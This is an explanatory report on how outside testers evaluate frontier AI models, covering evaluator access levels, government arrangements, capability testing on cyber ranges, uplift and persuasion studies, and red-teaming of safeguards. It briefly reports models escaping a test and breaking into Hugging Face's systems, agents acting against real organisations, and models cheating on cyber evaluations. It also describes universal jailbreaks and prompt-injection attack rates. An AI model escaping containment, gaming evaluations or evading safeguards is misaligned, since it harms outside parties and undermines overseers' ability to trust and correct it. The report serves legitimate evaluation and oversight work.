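Time is often the scarcest resource. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute estimated in 2024 that its lightest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report. Tests with substantial human work take another week or two, and the most thorough ones, which can include studies with volunteers, take several weeks. Testers with less than a week can therefore do little beyond the automated tests.

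A short test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, for example if an agent breaks into a simulated network on the second day. But if the agent fails, the testers may have lacked the time to give it better tools, fix a faulty test or run it again. A finding of no danger is therefore much weaker after five days of testing than after five weeks. The UK institute tries to save time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the testing on a similar model that is available earlier, but it would then have to show that the two models are similar enough.

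### Levels of access and the risk of leaks

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each setting what testers can do with the model, how much they know about it and how long they have to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning, with refusals and filters on or off | Outline of the training topics, the model's standing instructions and its safeguards | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
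| 2, "grey-box" | Also train the model on new examples and see how likely it considers each possible next word | Also a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in ability |
| 3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also the detailed make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

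Each level of access makes testers less likely to miss a danger, but it also gives them more that could leak. A skilled outsider can use the word probabilities in the second level to work out parts of a model's design. A dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a real cyberattack. Even an honest tester who works with several companies might accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

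Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, inviting testers to work on site and issuing accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the second level of access is already feasible, which is plausible because companies had granted most of its elements to someone before. The case for the third level is less certain, because by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model. The paper relies on public information, so some companies may have given more access privately.

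More of one kind of access does not make up for too little of another. For example, someone may have trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase, and testers who can only query the model may never type that phrase, even if they have the full training data. Extensive documentation is also of little use to a team that has only a few days to read it and report.

### Government arrangements in the UK, US and EU

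The UK's voluntary partnerships are flexible. They have let the institute move beyond studying finished models without needing a law that anticipated the work. In July 2026, for example, it described attacking the systems that companies use to monitor AI inside their own offices. But a company can offer only a few days of access, or none, and the institute can only try to persuade it to offer more.

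The United States also calls its system voluntary. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a framework in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department fully lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

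In August it was still unclear which agencies decide that a model is too risky, what standards they apply, whether independent experts can take part and how a company can appeal. Five senators asked these questions in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real, but objected that unpredictable restrictions make American models less dependable and could push customers towards Chinese ones. After this episode, a developer may also hesitate to refuse a voluntary review by a government that can shut off a product within hours.

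The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about time. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which under the code means at least 20 working days for most tests. This is a minimum, whereas the American period of 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, is a maximum. The code does not define "appropriate" access in detail. Charnock and colleagues match its wording to their three levels and read the first level as the least a signatory must provide, but the AI Office could disagree. Unlike the British and American arrangements, the code is backed by the office's enforcement powers.

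### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the two companies began letting independent evaluators work inside their offices. Pressure for this grew after July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

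In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

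Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, needs the company's approval to publish.

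METR's first reports under these terms appeared on 5 November. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know that they cannot check the argument and have to take much of it on trust.

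In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment despite the redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deeper access may lead to heavy redaction, since people inside a company see more of its secrets. Earlier in the year, METR had studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

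OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

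Some assessors will see more than outsiders could a year earlier. Apollo is to receive relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask for publication to be delayed, but Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do not let it request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

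Critics argue that this falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that the company can often approve the members of an assessment team and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, where staff often mention problems that never reach a formal document. An assessor who cannot see those messages may not know what to ask. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

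## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Once testers have access to a model, they evaluate its capabilities in much the same way for hacking, biology and fraud. They define a harmful task, build test tasks of graded difficulty and find out how long people need for them. They then give the model tools and a budget, run each task several times, score the runs, read the records and work out how uncertain the result is. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look harmless, or the reverse. Most of the examples below come from hacking, where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the most detail.

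### From a harmful task to a score

Testers split a scenario into the abilities an attacker would need, then build tasks for each ability at several levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a suite of 96 hacking tasks, 70 of which the institute uses for comparisons with older models. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

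Success rates have risen at both the apprentice and expert grades. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put success on apprentice tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

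To compare tasks, testers time how long skilled people take to do them, which might be ten minutes or ten hours. These times are called human baselines. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Baselines for long tasks are expensive because each one takes up a specialist's whole day, and the institute has only a few for its six longest tasks.

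Testers next choose what equipment to give the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They also limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a poor scaffold or a small limit, a model can score below its real ability. The work of avoiding this is called elicitation, and testers do not always have enough time for it. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its July comparison and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

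Chance also affects the result. The same agent can break into a test network on one attempt and get stuck on the next, so AISI usually makes five attempts at each short task and ten at each simulated network. The result then depends heavily on how testers combine the attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, its average score will be about 20%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 67% figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry without being noticed, and the 20% figure if they have only one chance.

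Scoring is simplest when the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, because it either finds the text or does not. For a long attack, testers count the completed steps. Written advice needs a grader, often another model, and the grader makes mistakes. In 2025 UK AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable these graders are.

A score doesn't show why an agent passed or failed a test, so testers also read transcripts, the records of everything the agent wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and faulty tools. Both count as failures in the score, although neither means that the model lacked the skill. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for an attack it may not be able to carry out. In July 2026 the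 institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Finally, testers state how far the result could be off. For its suite of short tasks, AISI draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, then draws runs of each task in the same way and recalculates the result. It repeats this process 1,000 times. The range covered by the middle 95% of the results shows how much the answer depends on which tasks and runs were sampled. The method cannot detect a fault that affects every run, such as a bad tool or a wrong estimate of how long a task takes a human.

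### Why low budgets understate ability

Testers used to set modest token limits. Older agents lost track of their work or kept repeating a mistake, so extra tokens raised the cost but made little difference to the results. Models released from about November 2025 benefit more from extra tokens. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular repeated some of their private tests with much higher token limits. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took nearly 50 million. With a limit of 10 million, testers would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

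In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If that pattern continued, going from 50 million to 500 million tokens would add about as much as going from 5 million to 50 million did. The gains can still be large enough to change a decision. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

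Low token limits distort results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour's work took millions of tokens, and a week's work would take billions. A fixed limit therefore stops the agent on the tasks that would reveal the most serious abilities.

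Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a low limit hides part of the difference between them. But the effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al.) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. On the medical set, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it fails. METR (2026) suggests that the score alone is enough if it barely changes as the budget grows, but that the result has to take the budget into account if the score keeps rising.

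A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 at the average price, before any repeats with other models or scaffolds. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes to estimate what an attacker would pay for one success. This figure is high when the limit is so low that nearly every attempt fails. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway. If money is short, it is sensible to set the limit where the cost per success is lowest.

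### The Last Ones

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves dozens of actions on several computers, and an early error can make all the later steps fail. AISI therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. No model finished the range with fewer than 30 million.

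In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish. GPT-5.5's first published result was 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives 3 of 10. It also reports 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

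Luck can greatly affect a score from only ten attempts. An exact 95% interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower limit is the success rate at which a score this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a score this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, for example, the lower limit is the number that gives 2.5% when raised to the twelfth power, or about 74%. The table gives the intervals for The Last Ones and for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI used later in the year.

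| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

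The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview are nearly the same, so these results give no reason to rank one above the other. Even the rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence that it was better. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before.

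The results show that both companies' models could sometimes take over a small, weakly protected network without human help. But the test range had a planted route for the attacker, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the models would do against a well-defended company.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network that was meant to be much harder to break into. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes Zero Energy as a simulation of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted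 internal traffic and automated security software. The builders did not deliberately leave a route through it. The agent started without a login, and its goal was to gain administrator control over the research section.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the cybersecurity test Zero Energy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The five hours in Engadget's headline refers to its fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

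These numbers support a clear difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models on this network. They do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, since neither failed. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The success rates of 12 of 12 here and 3 of 10 on The Last Ones are harder to compare because the networks and starting positions differ. A higher success rate on a network with stronger protections suggests a large improvement since April, but the two scores are not enough to calculate its size.

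The records support the same conclusion. The agents received only the goal, so they had to form ideas about how the systems worked, design experiments to test those ideas and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. This is partly why it regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolding, more money or a human guiding the agent could improve the result.

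The range was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. No human or AI defenders watched for the attack or responded to it. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the newest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents access to internal systems that they should have been able to reach only by breaking into other computers first. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute describing this as a position of "assumed compromise".

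The router mistake matters most when interpreting the 12 successes. The statistical interval does not account for it, because all the runs took place on the same network. The successes are good evidence that the models can get from a foothold inside a protected network to control of its most sensitive part, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The next version will test starting from inside and starting from outside separately.

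Some other differences from a real company made the network easier to attack, and others made it harder. The network was small and did not use cloud services, as most organisations now do. It also had no employees who might click on a bad link and no forgotten old machines, which give real attackers many of their opportunities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

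AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, a precaution that had become more important since July 2026, when agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations. AISI also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions.

A second set of tests makes the jump look less sudden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the grades are an imperfect measure of how difficult the challenges are for an AI model. Both evaluators still found an increase in capability.

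### Time horizons and how fast they double

A range gives a clear result for one network, but it is poor for tracking progress over several years. Models score zero for a long time, and once they succeed nearly every time, the range can't measure further improvement. To track trends, AISI uses a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

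To calculate a model's 80% time horizon, AISI plots the model's success rate on each short hacking task against the time the task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve, which generally falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate is for models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare old and new models, and because the latest ones would otherwise solve almost all the tasks.

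The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. In November 2025 AISI estimated it at eight months, and in February 2026 revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*d*) over a year.

| Doubling time | Growth over one year | A 16-minute horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2^(12/8) = about 2.8 times | About 45 minutes |
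| 4.7 months | 2^(12/4.7) = about 5.9 times | About 94 minutes |

The revision therefore doubled the expected growth over a year. Leaving out any single model moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revision does not depend on one unusual model. Other groups found similar rates with different tasks. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, from a study by the research firm Lyptus Research with ten security experts.

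Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. AISI had not presented its curve as a forecast, but anyone who used it as one would have underestimated the new models. A constant doubling time assumes a steady pace, but the pace had already changed once between the two estimates. The low token limit cannot explain the gap, because the new models beat the trend under the same limit. As of May, the institute could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

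AISI also could not tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Because the models almost never failed on long tasks, AISI had little data for estimating the task length at which the fitted success curve falls below 80%.

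The token limit makes the whole trend look slower than it is. With 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the best models' estimated horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a trend that doubles every 4.7 months were 60% steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year. This calculation shows how much forecasts can depend on the token limit a tester chooses, but it is only an illustration, since AISI did not measure the two trends over the same period.

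### How far behind the open-weight models are

The models best at hacking have so far been closed, so their developers can monitor users and withdraw access. Open-weight models lag behind them, and defenders have the length of that lag to prepare before an ability becomes available without those controls.

AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model with about the same score and comparing the release dates. In its July 2026 results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. The institute gives less weight to the second comparison because it has few ranges. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

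The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price per run lets an attacker make many more attempts, though it does not always make a success cheap, since DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others.

Neither open-weight model in those comparisons had reached the level of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which would be the most important case to test. In July, the British and American institutes together tested a stronger candidate, Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11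 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That five-month gap is within the lag AISI had already measured. Kimi K3's one success came about three months after Mythos Preview's first, which might suggest that the lag had shrunk to three months, but the average is a better guide because it uses all ten attempts.

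The institutes also gave the model 41 tasks that required turning a known weakness in a web browser's software into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, with credit for partial progress, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the program does, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The exact 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate has an upper limit of about 9%, so this gap is much too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts, whereas the institutes had to turn off the American models' safeguards to make the comparison fair.

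After Zero Energy, the NCSC used a lag of four to six months between closed and open-weight models to predict that open-weight models with abilities like the Astra models' would probably appear during 2027. The prediction assumes that the lag will not grow after a sudden jump by the closed models. Kimi K3 is only modest evidence for this, since three months after the April jump it had matched the closed models from before the jump.

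### Measuring the effect on people

All these tests measure what an agent can do alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which would require an uplift study. Such a study randomly assigns people to work with or without a model, so that the more talented or motivated people don't all end up in one group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 77 of them access to AI models and let the other 76 use only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. The groups hardly differed on the main measure, which was completing the core of this work. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

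With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

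This is weaker than the government's summary of AISI's work a few months earlier. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, but its press release gave no numbers or comparison group. Both statements could be true if they describe different tasks. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from the much stronger models of late 2026. Trials like this take months to plan, run and analyse, and models improve in the meantime.

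Persuasion is easier to study on a large scale, since the experiment can take place online. On 4 December 2025 the journal *Science* published a study by AISI and academic partners, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, the researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They measured participants' views on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the people whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group. Some participants read a short message instead of talking to the model.

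On average, a conversation moved people's views by about 9 points compared with the control group. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also found that additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so 27% on a 9-point effect is about 2.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than one point on average. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the models that persuaded best also made more false claims.

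With so many participants, chance is a minor concern. A bigger concern is that the effect might not be as large outside the experiment. The researchers paid people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot for several minutes, which most voters would have little reason to do. A change of a few points on an opinion scale also might not change how someone votes.

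## Testing safeguards and how models behave

A capability score shows what a model can do once testers have removed the obstacles. It does not show whether a determined person could get harmful help from the public version with its safeguards on, or whether the model does what people intended when nobody is attacking it. Testers need a skilled human attacker to test the safeguards, and a situation in which the model could misbehave without being asked to test its behaviour.

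### Setting up a safeguard test

A released model usually has several layers of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in April, describes the layers meant to stop people from using it for hacking. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast filter also picks out material about cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that look dangerous, and it gives verified defenders wider access because their job includes looking for weaknesses in software.

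A red team, which attacks a system with permission, tries to get past these layers. A method that works is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a range of forbidden requests.

Before the attack starts, the testers need a list of requests that the system must block. A request for help breaking into a hospital's network clearly belongs on it, but a request to explain how a well-known virus spread may not, because students and defenders ask the same thing. For the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. For some of the biology tests, experts wrote their own scoring rules, which makes the tests less likely to cover only what the company had prepared for.

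The testers also have to decide how skilled the attacker is and how long the attack may last. An amateur who pastes in a prompt from a forum is a much weaker threat than a specialist who studies each refusal and adapts. If the company doesn't ban the testers' accounts as it would ban a criminal's, the test leaves out one of the protections.

The result can also depend on whether the team tests the model alone or the whole system. In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model to give forbidden answers, but the monitoring model caught the high-priority cases. The model would have failed if tested alone. Testing the whole system comes closer to what a member of the public would face, though in this case the protection depended heavily on one monitor.

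### Hours of expert effort

Skilled red teams nearly always succeed, so success alone is a poor measure of a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK institute's researchers had broken every system they tested, but that the time it took varied. For some models, it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. The AI Security Institute similarly reports that breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another's.

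The time it takes to break a model's safeguards also reflects where developers have put their effort. Davies reports that getting past them took 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Davies concludes that the gains in resistance came from engineering work on safeguards.

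Measuring how many hours it takes to get past a safeguard is useful because testers can compare that with the time a real attacker would be willing to spend. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to get past stops hardly anyone. One that takes a specialist seven hours would put off most casual users but probably not an organised criminal group.

Expert hours are an imperfect measure. Another team might be faster, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without any skill. Automation could also make expert hours less relevant. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even when a jailbreak works, the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

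Some tests measure an attacker's effort in attempts instead of hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts are easy to count and repeat, which makes them useful for comparing models, but 15 attempts from a fixed collection of attacks are a poor guide to what an expert could do in a day.

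### The GPT-5.5 case

When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. This was a serious weakness in a model that could sometimes take over a small simulated company network by itself.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that they worked, because the version it received for final testing had a configuration problem. Separate outside red teams had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. This shows that OpenAI had fixed some known weaknesses, but not how long the institute's experts would have needed to find a new one in the released version. The six-hour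 figure applies only to an earlier version.

Normally, the red team finds a weakness and reports it privately, the company fixes it, and the team tests again. The team repeats the old attack and then looks for a new one, because a company can block a specific attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Someone also has to check that the fix has not blocked legitimate work. For example, OpenAI asked a group of security advisers where its safeguards might get in the way of defenders.

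The US centre has worked with OpenAI in a similar way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new weaknesses that the centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The centre's staff first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but after more analysis they built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

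The process starts again with each new model. The news site Forkast reported that the UK institute had also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and that these worked for long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

### How a safety case uses the result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In May 2025 UK AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse. The time a red team needs to get past the safeguards can be one piece of evidence, but it means little unless the argument also covers how much harm the model could help with if it had no safeguards, how many people would try to misuse it, and how quickly the company would notice and respond.

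Suppose an expert needs six hours to find a jailbreak, and each new one is as hard to find as the last. If the company takes 30 days to discover and block each jailbreak, an attacker can get a month of harmful use from six hours of work. If the company takes one day, the attacker needs 30 × 6 = 180 hours of work for the same month of use. The red team's result is the same in both cases, but it supports a much stronger safety case for the faster company.

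A safety case for GPT-5.5 would have lacked results from the second test. OpenAI could use its own results instead, and an internal review group did conclude that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. But that part of the safety case would then rest on the developer's evidence, which outside testing is supposed to check.

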